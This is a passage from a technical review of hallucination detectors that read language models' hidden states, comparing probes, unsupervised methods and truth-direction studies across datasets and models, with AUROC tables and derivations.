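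| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Labels don't remove the problem, since the probes were supervised and their training data contained the same type of error as the test. With a typical cut-off, the LLaMA probe caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

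Unsupervised detectors that read hidden states are likely to have at least as much trouble, though Cheang and colleagues did not test them. In LLaMA's hidden states, unassociated hallucinations form a visible cluster apart from the correct answers, while associated hallucinations overlap with them almost completely. A method that looks for the most prominent pattern would therefore be more likely to detect whether the model is recalling something than whether its answer is true.

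An experiment with refusals supports the same conclusion. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% rate for questions it had answered correctly.

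These results come from errors the models happened to make, so the two types could differ in other ways. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the strength of the association. They invented 20,000 people and gave each one six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained small language models on descriptions of some of these people.

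When $\rho$ was 0, some detectors worked well. As $\rho$ rose, detection got worse for every type of method Wang and colleagues tried, including linear probes, and by $\rho = 0.9$ most detectors had failed. This is stronger evidence that misleading associations cause the difficulty, because little else changed between the experiments. They found a similar pattern in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B: detection was worse when the things named in the question and in the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

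### How does the mix of errors change a score?

If a detector handles one type of error better than another, its AUROC depends on how common each type is. Let $w$ be the share of false answers that are unassociated. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{unassociated}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{associated}}$$

This follows from the definition of AUROC, because a random false answer is unassociated with probability $w$ and associated with probability $1-w$. The formula is exact for a fixed score, such as the probability of the answer, as long as the correct answers stay the same. With LLaMA's values of 0.86 and 0.49, it gives:

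| Share of errors that are unassociated | AUROC of answer probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 |
| 84%, as in Cheang and colleagues' LLaMA data | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 0.49 |

The same detector could therefore look fairly good on one dataset and almost useless on another, even if its ability to detect each type of error stayed the same. Supervised probes are more complicated because what they learn depends on the mix of error types in their training data. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA probes on both types together, the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

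If only 20% of errors were unassociated, that would be a lower share than any in their data, where it was about 70% even for the most popular people. But TruthfulQA's questions, unlike theirs, are designed to mislead, so associated hallucinations may be much more common there.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of functional groups inside language models, offers some support for this idea. It attributes errors on TruthfulQA to weak checking of misleading premises and associations, and errors on NQ Open to poor coordination between the parts of the model that retrieve facts. These are interpretations of internal patterns, not counts of each type of error, but they fit the earlier results for EigenScore, which trailed the supervised probe most on TruthfulQA and least on NQ Open.

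### Does the mix differ between models?

Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, sorted errors differently, by whether a model repeats them. They asked four models each question three times and kept the questions on which all three answers were wrong. They called an error a "ghost" if at least two of the answers agreed, and "flickering" if all three differed. In one example of a ghost, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football.

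Ghosts were harder to detect than flickering errors with every model and dataset. For a detector that measures agreement, this result is partly circular, because ghosts are defined by agreement. Darshan and colleagues therefore tried other measures, including the average distance in meaning between the full responses. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, this measure's AUROC was 0.89 on flickering errors and 0.63 on ghosts.

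The share of ghosts ranged from 16% to 77% across the models and datasets, but most of that range comes from one model, Dream, where the share was 16% to 30%. Dream is a diffusion model, which fills in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, had 65% to 77%. The two conventional models were much closer to each other, with 59% to 77% for Qwen and 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B.

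The shares also depend on what counts as the same answer, which the figures above judge by comparing words. When Darshan and colleagues instead required each answer to imply the other, the share on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, fell from 59% to 23% for Qwen and from 65% to 56% for Llama. Given how much harder ghosts were to detect, the difference between the two models' shares would change a detector's AUROC by about 1 point when answers are matched by words and about 7 points when they must imply each other.

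A change of up to 7 points could explain many of the smaller differences between models. It can't easily explain the 25-point fall in CCS's score on SciQ when Park and colleagues switched from LLaMA to Qwen. If Qwen's errors had been that much harder to detect, the supervised probe should have done worse too, but its score rose by 4 points.

Ghosts also differ from associated hallucinations. On PopQA, Darshan and colleagues found that a subject's popularity did not explain which errors were ghosts, whereas Cheang and colleagues found associated hallucinations mostly among popular people. One published ghost is an answer from Llama that repeats three times that it can't determine which cathedral the question means, which is a repeated failure to answer rather than a confident false belief. *The Detectability Gap* is therefore good evidence that models differ in how often they repeat errors,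 but only indirect evidence about what their hidden states contain.

The clearest sign that the model matters comes from 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA's error was a ghost and Dream's was flickering, while the reverse happened on only 17. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different wrong titles. (The correct answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*.)

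### Can the type of error reverse a ranking?

HaloScope's ranking can reverse when most answers are false, as the previous section showed. The clustering that Cheang and colleagues found could cause this reversal at a lower error rate.

HaloScope expects false answers to lie far from the average, but unassociated hallucinations lie close together. Suppose every hidden state has length 1 and all the false answers are unassociated. Let $a$ be the average cosine similarity among false answers, $b$ the average among true answers, and $c$ the average between the two groups. If $\pi$ is again the share of false answers, a short calculation shows that false answers are closer to the overall average than true ones when

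$$\pi(a-c) > (1-\pi)(b-c)$$

If both groups are equally clustered, this happens when more than half of the answers are false, as before. For LLaMA, where $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the error rate at which the reversal occurs depends on $c$, which Cheang and colleagues do not report. That rate would be 29% if $c$ were 0 and 20% if $c$ were 0.1. If $c$ were 0.2 or more, false answers would be closer to the average at any error rate.

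This gives us reason to expect problems but doesn't show that they occur. HaloScope measures distance along only a few directions, and it uses hidden states from the end of the answer, where the shared wording of the prompts may matter less. Its AUROC also stayed above 0.5 in the live-generation tests that Park and Du and their colleagues ran.

Scores that measure how much answers vary can also reverse when a model repeats a popular myth more consistently than it gives correct answers, because the myth then looks more trustworthy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a method that samples ten answers and measures how much their hidden states vary. Its AUROC was 0.82 on HaluBench but only 0.27 on TruthfulQA, where reversing the ranking would have given 0.73. They attribute the reversal on TruthfulQA to myths that the model repeats confidently and with little variation.

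The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The method is described as feeding the variances to a logistic probe. If that probe had been trained on labelled answers from TruthfulQA, it should have learned to treat low variance as a sign of hallucination. EigenScore is a cleaner example because it has no trained parts. It also fell below 0.5 on TruthfulQA with two of the models described earlier, a smaller reversal in the same direction.

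### Do models contain truths they don't state?

Several studies have found information in hidden states that is hard to explain by recall alone. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the amount of useful information depends heavily on the token. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most of it is at "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at tokens like "Hartford", 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the full answer. The best method that used only the model's output reached 0.75.

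The advantage was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.83 compared with 0.79). Orgad and colleagues also compared the probe with only one output-based method at a time. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes the fair point that a good score from hidden states does not show how much they add to output-based signals. To measure that, the probe should be compared with several of those signals combined.

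Orgad and colleagues then had each model answer the same question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of question, including those on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Some improvement was likely on these questions because they were selected for having a wrong usual answer. But a probe that detected only whether an answer was the model's usual one would have chosen the wrong answer.

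Their results on types of error are closer to those of Cheang and colleagues. On TriviaQA, a probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that led to many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test of what a model has stored. A probe that judges one answer per question might succeed by detecting uncertainty, since a model can have signs that an answer is wrong without containing the right one. They therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question:

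$$K = \frac{\text{number of right–wrong pairs with the right answer ranked higher}}{\text{number of right–wrong pairs}}$$

This design matters for the argument about recall because every answer to a question concerns the same subject, so the subject's popularity can't help to rank the answers.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. They compared a supervised probe with three scores based on the models' output probabilities. The probe ranked answers better than all three scores for every model and every type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first when the researchers added it to the list.

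One of their examples closely resembles an associated hallucination. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong answer. The hidden states therefore still contained information about the correct answer, despite the misleading link to BMW.

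That does not make the probe a good detector. It gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.47 and "Volvo" 0.08, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both right answers. A detector is usually given one answer to a question, so that answer's score must be compared with the scores of answers to other questions. Ranking several answers to the same question is easier, but it requires having the other answers.

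Models also appear to make confident errors on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a significant share of these errors remained even at high certainty, and *HACK* (2025) found them in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Hidden knowledge would be most useful for detecting these errors, because methods based on uncertainty are likely to miss them.

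### Two sources of information

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile some of these results. The researchers trained probes on 12 models and four sets of questions, then blocked the flow of information from the important words of the question to the answer. This changed some of the probes' predictions, mostly those involving popular subjects and questions the model answered well. The unchanged predictions more often involved obscure subjects.

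For the second group, the verdicts also changed little when Luo and colleagues removed the question and had the model read only its answer. But whether an answer is true depends on the question. "Columbia" is correct for the capital of South Carolina and wrong for the capital of Ohio. The probe must have been using something other than the answer's truth, perhaps how common or specific the answer was.

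Separate probes for the two groups improved detection. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and from 0.70 to 0.75 on Natural Questions. A second method, which adjusted the attention from the answer to the question, reached 0.83 and 0.79. These gains suggest that a single probe mixes different kinds of information, but much of the difficulty remains.

### What happens when researchers change the hidden states?

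A probe can show that hidden states contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Intervention experiments test whether the model uses it by changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the output. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a typical design. The model reads a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and answers "Yes" or "No". Researchers add a candidate truth direction to the hidden states of false statements, which should turn "No" into "Yes", and remove it from those of true statements, which should turn "Yes" into "No".

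*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) concluded, from probes and causal evidence of this kind, that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a line. This seriously challenges the view that hidden states reflect only recall, because the models separate true statements from false ones even when the places they describe are equally familiar.

But the evidence mostly comes from giving models statements about simple facts. A direction that tracked only whether a statement matched a strong association would also separate "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A test that distinguishes the two explanations needs statements where the association is misleading, such as "Obama was born in Chicago". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts, and fail when a model has to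 compute and store intermediate results to judge a statement.

### What explains the remaining 0.63 to 0.69?

Even on associated hallucinations, Cheang and colleagues' probes did better than chance. The obvious interpretation is that the hidden states contain a weak signal of truth. Predictions based on the answer's probability or the subject's popularity were close to chance on the same LLaMA answers, so the probe was using more than these two measures.

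However, the way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors could produce a similar score without any information about truth. Every associated hallucination depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does, while the correct answers lie on both sides of that average. Suppose half of them lie below it. A detector that measured only dependence on the name would rank every associated hallucination above that half. If it did no better than chance on the other half, its AUROC would be

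$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

This is higher than either probe's score. The probes may not have measured dependence on the name this accurately, but the calculation shows that 0.69 is weak evidence for a signal of truth. A probe could also do better than chance by recognising the type of question from the prompt's wording if, for instance, the models were right more often about dates of birth than about mothers.

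The scores may also be too low. Cheang and colleagues analysed the last token of the prompt, and their probe seems to use the same position, but Orgad and colleagues found much more information at the answer itself, at least with Mistral. A better test would use the hidden states at the answer and compare associated hallucinations with correct answers that address the same type of question and depend equally on the name.

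## Why does a detector that works on one dataset or model fail on the next?

A detector can fail on new data even if the mix of errors stays the same. Its scores may be higher on some subjects than on others, or the direction that separates true answers from false ones may change. Models also differ in which layers hold the useful information.

### Do scores mean the same thing in every subject?

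Yeats and colleagues tested this with questions on multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question with a prewritten reply containing a number. To make a reply false, they added a whole number to the correct answer, using larger numbers for more serious errors.

They compared LLM-Check's hidden score and attention score with matrix entropy, a related statistic that researchers had not previously used to detect hallucinations. Matrix entropy starts from the same singular values $s_i$ as the hidden score, but turns their squares into shares of the total:

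$$q_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2} \qquad \text{Matrix entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i$$

It is 0 when all the token vectors lie along one line and reaches its maximum of $\log m$ when $m$ directions are equally strong. The table gives the AUROC of each statistic for the largest errors.

| Subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
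| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three pooled | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Pooled, as calculated below | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The hidden score fell from 0.92 on multiplication to 0.57 on the pooled questions because scores differed more between subjects than between true and false replies. A short calculation shows how much damage this can do. With three equally common subjects, a random false reply and a random true one share a subject a third of the time, and the detector then does as well as it does within that subject. For the other pairs, suppose the subjects' scores lie so far apart that the reply from the higher-scoring subject always gets the higher score. That reply is the false one half the time, so

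$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{average within subjects}} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5$$

The results in the last row of the table almost match the measured ones. The match is partly luck, since the best layer differed between subjects, but it suggests that the subject determined the outcome of nearly every comparison between subjects. With baselines this far apart, a single cut-off would flag almost every reply in one subject and almost none in another. This can also happen within a single dataset that mixes subjects, as TruthfulQA does.

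Yeats and colleagues also built replies with other faults. These are the pooled results for the most serious version of each:

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged with a word such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answers a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeats itself with inconsistent numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Stops too early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

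All three statistics detected irrelevant replies much better than wrong numbers, so a detector that works on a dataset of irrelevant answers may fail on one of wrong dates. Matrix entropy detected every inconsistent repetition, but this may largely reflect length. Its maximum grows with the number of tokens, repetition makes a reply longer, and its ranking was reversed on cut-off replies, which are shorter.

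### Can altered answers fix the baseline?

The repair that Yeats and colleagues propose is to compare each reply with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the reply, run all six copies through the model, and calculate

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{s}$$

where $f$ is the original reply's score, $\mu$ is the average score of the copies, and $s$ measures how far the copies' scores spread around that average. A correct reply should score lower than its altered copies, while a wrong one should not stand out from them.

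Suppose a correct multiplication reply has a hidden score of 3.0, and its copies average 3.4 with a spread of 0.1. A correct history reply has a hidden score of 5.0, and its copies average 5.4 with the same spread. The raw scores differ by 2.0, but both normalised scores are −4 because each reply scores four spreads below the average of its copies.

On the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. Removing differences between subjects cannot explain the whole gain, because the hidden score averaged only 0.68 on these errors within single subjects. The comparison with altered copies also removes differences between individual questions, much as Gekhman and colleagues did by ranking several answers to the same question.

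The method needs no true/false labels, but it has to find the answer inside the reply and change it sensibly. That is easy for a number in a fixed template. Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could locate the answer in ordinary text, but the changes would still have to suit the subject. For a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, someone would need a list of plausible wrong authors, and a three-paragraph explanation has no obvious altered versions. The design of the test may also help the method, because when a reply is too high by 1, one of its six altered copies is the correct answer.

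### Does the truth direction change between datasets?

Lee and colleagues estimated a separate truth direction for TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial in each of their three models. The cosine similarity between the directions of two datasets averaged only about 0.12, though this is about nine times what two random directions would give. A direction from one dataset was therefore a poor match for another dataset.

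When Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.85. They conclude that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination, and that each type has its own direction. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two halves also share a format and a way of writing false answers. Directions that tracked these shared features instead of hallucination would also be similar within TruthfulQA and dissimilar between datasets.

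A small pilot with one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions with answers the model wrote itself to the same questions. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the supplied answers. The truth direction estimated from those answers scored only 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is no better than chance with 817 examples. It had a similarity of −0.095 to the direction estimated from the model's own answers. Although the pilot was small, its results are a strong reason for caution about using supplied answers to set up a detector for answers a model generates.

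Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar problem when models generated all the answers. They trained linear probes on seven sets of questions. Probes for the three general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, worked on one another's data, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. When a probe was trained on six sets together, performance still dropped a lot on the seventh. No weighted combination of the six separate probes matched a probe trained on the seventh set, so the direction needed for that set was not simply a mixture of the others. In a two-dimensional plot, the hidden states clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

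*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports the same pattern in five models. The similarity between the directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA was never above 0.31, and for most pairs it was below 0.17.

### Is there also a shared direction?

Other researchers have found that models represent truth in much the same way across subjects. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler investigated why earlier classifiers failed on negated sentences. They found two directions that together separate true statements from false ones, whether or not the statements are negated. They call the result universal because several models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B, each have such a pair of directions. They report 94% accuracy on simple statements.

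Negation can make a detector fail if its direction tracks whether a city and a country belong together rather than whether the sentence is true. Such a direction correctly separates "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Australia". But it classifies "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because the names don't match, even though the sentence is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found this reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe trained on sentences without "not" had an AUROC near 0 on sentences with it.

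By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the other. Their two-direction result may therefore describe an intermediate stage in the model's processing.

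In the same study, a probe could do well on a new topic but poorly on a harder version of its own task. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on statements about cities at layer 25, but it did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained to judge counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained on counts over five reached 0.82. The number of steps seems to have mattered more than the topic, although the harder statements were also longer.

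Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried to find a direction shared across datasets by training on more varied data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. With training data from 41 datasets, accuracy on those eight rose to about 70% for LLaMA2-7b-chat, even though none of the training tasks was of the same type as the test tasks. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the training data mattered far more than the amount.

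This is good evidence that something transfers, but 70% accuracy is too low for a reliable detector when guessing gives 50%. The datasets supplied all the answers, including false ones that GPT-4 had written to be convincing. The probes used the outputs of individual attention heads, which worked at least 3 points better than the hidden states of whole layers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are right because general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a general direction can exist even when training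 on one dataset doesn't find it. But this joint probe was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on, and Ying and colleagues warn that it might still miss a new kind of deception.

They also question cosine similarity as a measure. It counts every direction in hidden-state space equally, but their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. A disagreement between two probes along a direction in which nothing varies has no effect on their scores. Their alternative weights each direction by its variance in the test data:

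$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the two entries of the hidden states are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine similarity between the weights is −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. Weighting each entry by its variance raises the similarity to 0.995, because the first entry determines nearly all of the variation in both scores.

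The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This close fit isn't very surprising, since the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Users also can't use the weighted similarity to predict failure before they have labels for the new dataset, because $w_B$ is a probe trained with those labels. But the result means that a low cosine alone is weak evidence against a shared direction. The transfer failures that Lee and Azizian and their colleagues measured directly are much stronger evidence.

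The optimistic and pessimistic studies probably differ most in what "true" refers to. Bürger and colleagues, and most of the others who found a shared direction, asked whether a model that reads a statement represents it as true. Azizian and colleagues asked whether an answer the model has just written is correct. If a model represents its own mistake as true, a direction that tracks this representation will give the mistake a high score. The results of Lee and colleagues' pilot fit this explanation, but they could equally reflect differences in style between the model's answers and the supplied ones.

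Changes in direction between datasets mainly hurt detectors set up on one dataset and used on another. These changes can't easily explain why CCS did well on some of Park and colleagues' datasets and badly on others, because researchers normally fit CCS and HaloScope afresh to each dataset. They also have to choose HaloScope's label-based settings again each time.

### Why do results differ between models?

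The easiest difference to measure is which layer works best. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues' probes worked best at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Mistral-7B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen has 28 layers and the other two have 32, so the best layer was 44%, 50% and 64% of the way through. Within each model, changing the dataset moved the best layer by at most two layers. The dataset mattered more for Yeats and colleagues' statistics, which worked best at layers 30 and 31 on multiplication but mostly at layers 14 to 16 on history and counting.

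Lee and colleagues also measured what a wrong choice costs. The table gives the AUROC of a supervised probe, averaged over the three models.

| Layer used | TruthfulQA | Average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.855 | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 0.917 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| Best for each model and dataset | 0.940 | 0.952 |
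| Average of predictions from five good layers | 0.942 | 0.954 |

Always using the middle layer lowered the score by about 1 point on average, and the worst rule in the table lowered it by 8.5 points on TruthfulQA. The choice of layer therefore matters, but for a supervised probe it can't cause a drop close to CCS's 25 points. An unsupervised detector could lose more, because the most prominent pattern may change from one layer to the next even when the information about truth remains.

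Elaborate ways of choosing layers may not help much. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. They first used "critical" layers, where the average hidden states for true and false text differed most in direction. They then tried randomly chosen layers in SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. These did as well or better on precision, recall and a score combining the two, though the paper tested only one random set.

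The same method did worse with Mistral-7B. Gupta and Buscaldi note that such tokens were much rarer in Mistral's data (0.48% of tokens, compared with 2.4% for SmolLM2) and that they can't separate the effects of depth, size and training. On Mistral's text, the method found the starting points about as well from SmolLM2's hidden states as from Mistral's own. This suggests that the difficulty came at least partly from the text, and not only from uninformative hidden states in Mistral. The test contained just 57 starting points, so neither explanation is secure.

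Lee and colleagues generally found detection easier in larger models. Across 25 models, the best single-layer AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from about 0.87 for the smallest, with around half a billion parameters, to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. On HaluEval, however, the 70B version of Llama-3.1 scored slightly below the 8B one, although they describe the rise as steady. These tests also used supplied answers rather than ones the models generated. When Park and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B answer the SciQ questions itself, SAPLMA scored only 58.4. The mistakes a larger model still makes may be harder to detect, but these studies didn't test that.

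Instruction tuning had little effect on detection in ordinary true/false text, raising Lee and colleagues' average for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.951 to 0.959. It had a larger effect on detection in answers that give in to a user. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on four of their kinds of truth and tested it on such answers. Its AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version, and they found similar changes in smaller Llama models and in Qwen. A detector tuned on a base model may therefore miss errors in the chat model built from it.

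Unusually large activations are a more speculative cause. If a few entries of the hidden state take extreme values, they could dominate any score based on distance or variance, and models might differ in how extreme those values are. Ying and colleagues found that variance is concentrated in few dimensions, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that individual entries are responsible. Chen and colleagues clipped extreme values, which helped by less than 2 points. Lee and colleagues rescaled every entry to the same variance before running their detectors, and HaloScope still did poorly, so large single entries were probably not its main problem in that test. None of these studies tested whether differences in extreme values between models predict a detector's failures.

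### Do follow-up questions help?

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, tried to avoid the problem by measuring how a detector's score changes during a conversation. Their method, SpikeScore, starts with a SAPLMA probe trained on labelled answers from one dataset. After the model answers a question, the software asks follow-up questions, and the probe scores the reply at each of 20 turns. They expected a model to be more likely to contradict itself if its first answer was false.

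With $S_k$ as the score at turn $k$, SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the sequence:

$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left|S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}\right|$$

Scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2, while three scores of 0.8 give 0. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the result unchanged, so it doesn't matter if a new subject raises or lowers all the probe's scores equally. This helps more directly with shifted baselines than with changed directions, because the probe still has to respond to something useful in the new subject.

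Deng and colleagues trained on each of six datasets in turn and tested on the other five. The datasets covered trivia, common sense, reading, conversation and mathematics. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Model | SAPLMA alone | EigenScore | SpikeScore with perplexity | SpikeScore with SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.646 | 0.679 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.696 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
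| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.664 | 0.674 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.694 | 0.711 | 0.787 |

SAPLMA was barely better than guessing on new datasets, and EigenScore beat it with every model. SpikeScore's follow-up questions added 17 to 21 points to SAPLMA. They also helped when perplexity replaced the trained probe, which removes the need for labelled training data. SpikeScore had a smaller advantage over its best rival, ICR Probe, a supervised method that tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer. ICR Probe averaged about 0.74 with each of the four models. SpikeScore was nearly level with it on two models and about 4 points ahead on the other two.

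Deng and colleagues also prove that a false answer's SpikeScore will exceed a true one's at least 77.5% of the time if false answers average more than twice the score of true ones and neither group's scores spread too widely. They took these conditions from their own measurements, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same separation in a new subject, where the averages and spreads could be different.

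The method needs 19 extra replies for each answer it checks, so it loses most of the speed advantage of using hidden states. Like EigenScore, it may also miss errors that the model repeats consistently, because 20 turns of the same mistake would produce no spike.

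## How much of the variation comes from the tests themselves?

A detector's score depends partly on who wrote the answers, how the researchers graded them, and how they programmed the detector. Differences in any of these can make the same method look reliable in one paper and useless in another.

### Can a program succeed without seeing the model?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran their 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. They added a control that compares only the text, without access to the model. If this control scores well on a dataset, a detector that also scores well there may have learned nothing about truth from the hidden states. The table gives AUROC for the control and some of the detectors.

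| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth | MedHallu | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Their own supervised probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA (supervised) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
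| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Variance across ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The control reached 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that four of the six datasets put the correct answer in the prompt, so a program can do well by comparing pieces of text. Their probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this format, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Changing the format may also have changed the error rate and how answers were marked, so the leaked answer may not account for the whole drop. Still, a high score on HaluEval in this format is not evidence that a detector has found information about truth in the hidden states.

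The leak can't explain why most label-free methods scored so low. HaloScope, MIND and EigenScore scored at or near 0.50 on HaluEval, where the text alone was enough to identify the hallucinated answers, and no higher than 0.59 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established detectors fail.

### Is that conclusion sound?

SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval is a reason for doubt, because a simplified version of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe scored 0.95 on the same data. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to detect most of the hallucinations. SAPLMA reads only the last token at one layer, while the other probe joins the hidden states from four layers and averages over all the answer's tokens. If the last token held too little of that information, HaloScope, which also reads the last token, would have been limited in the same way.

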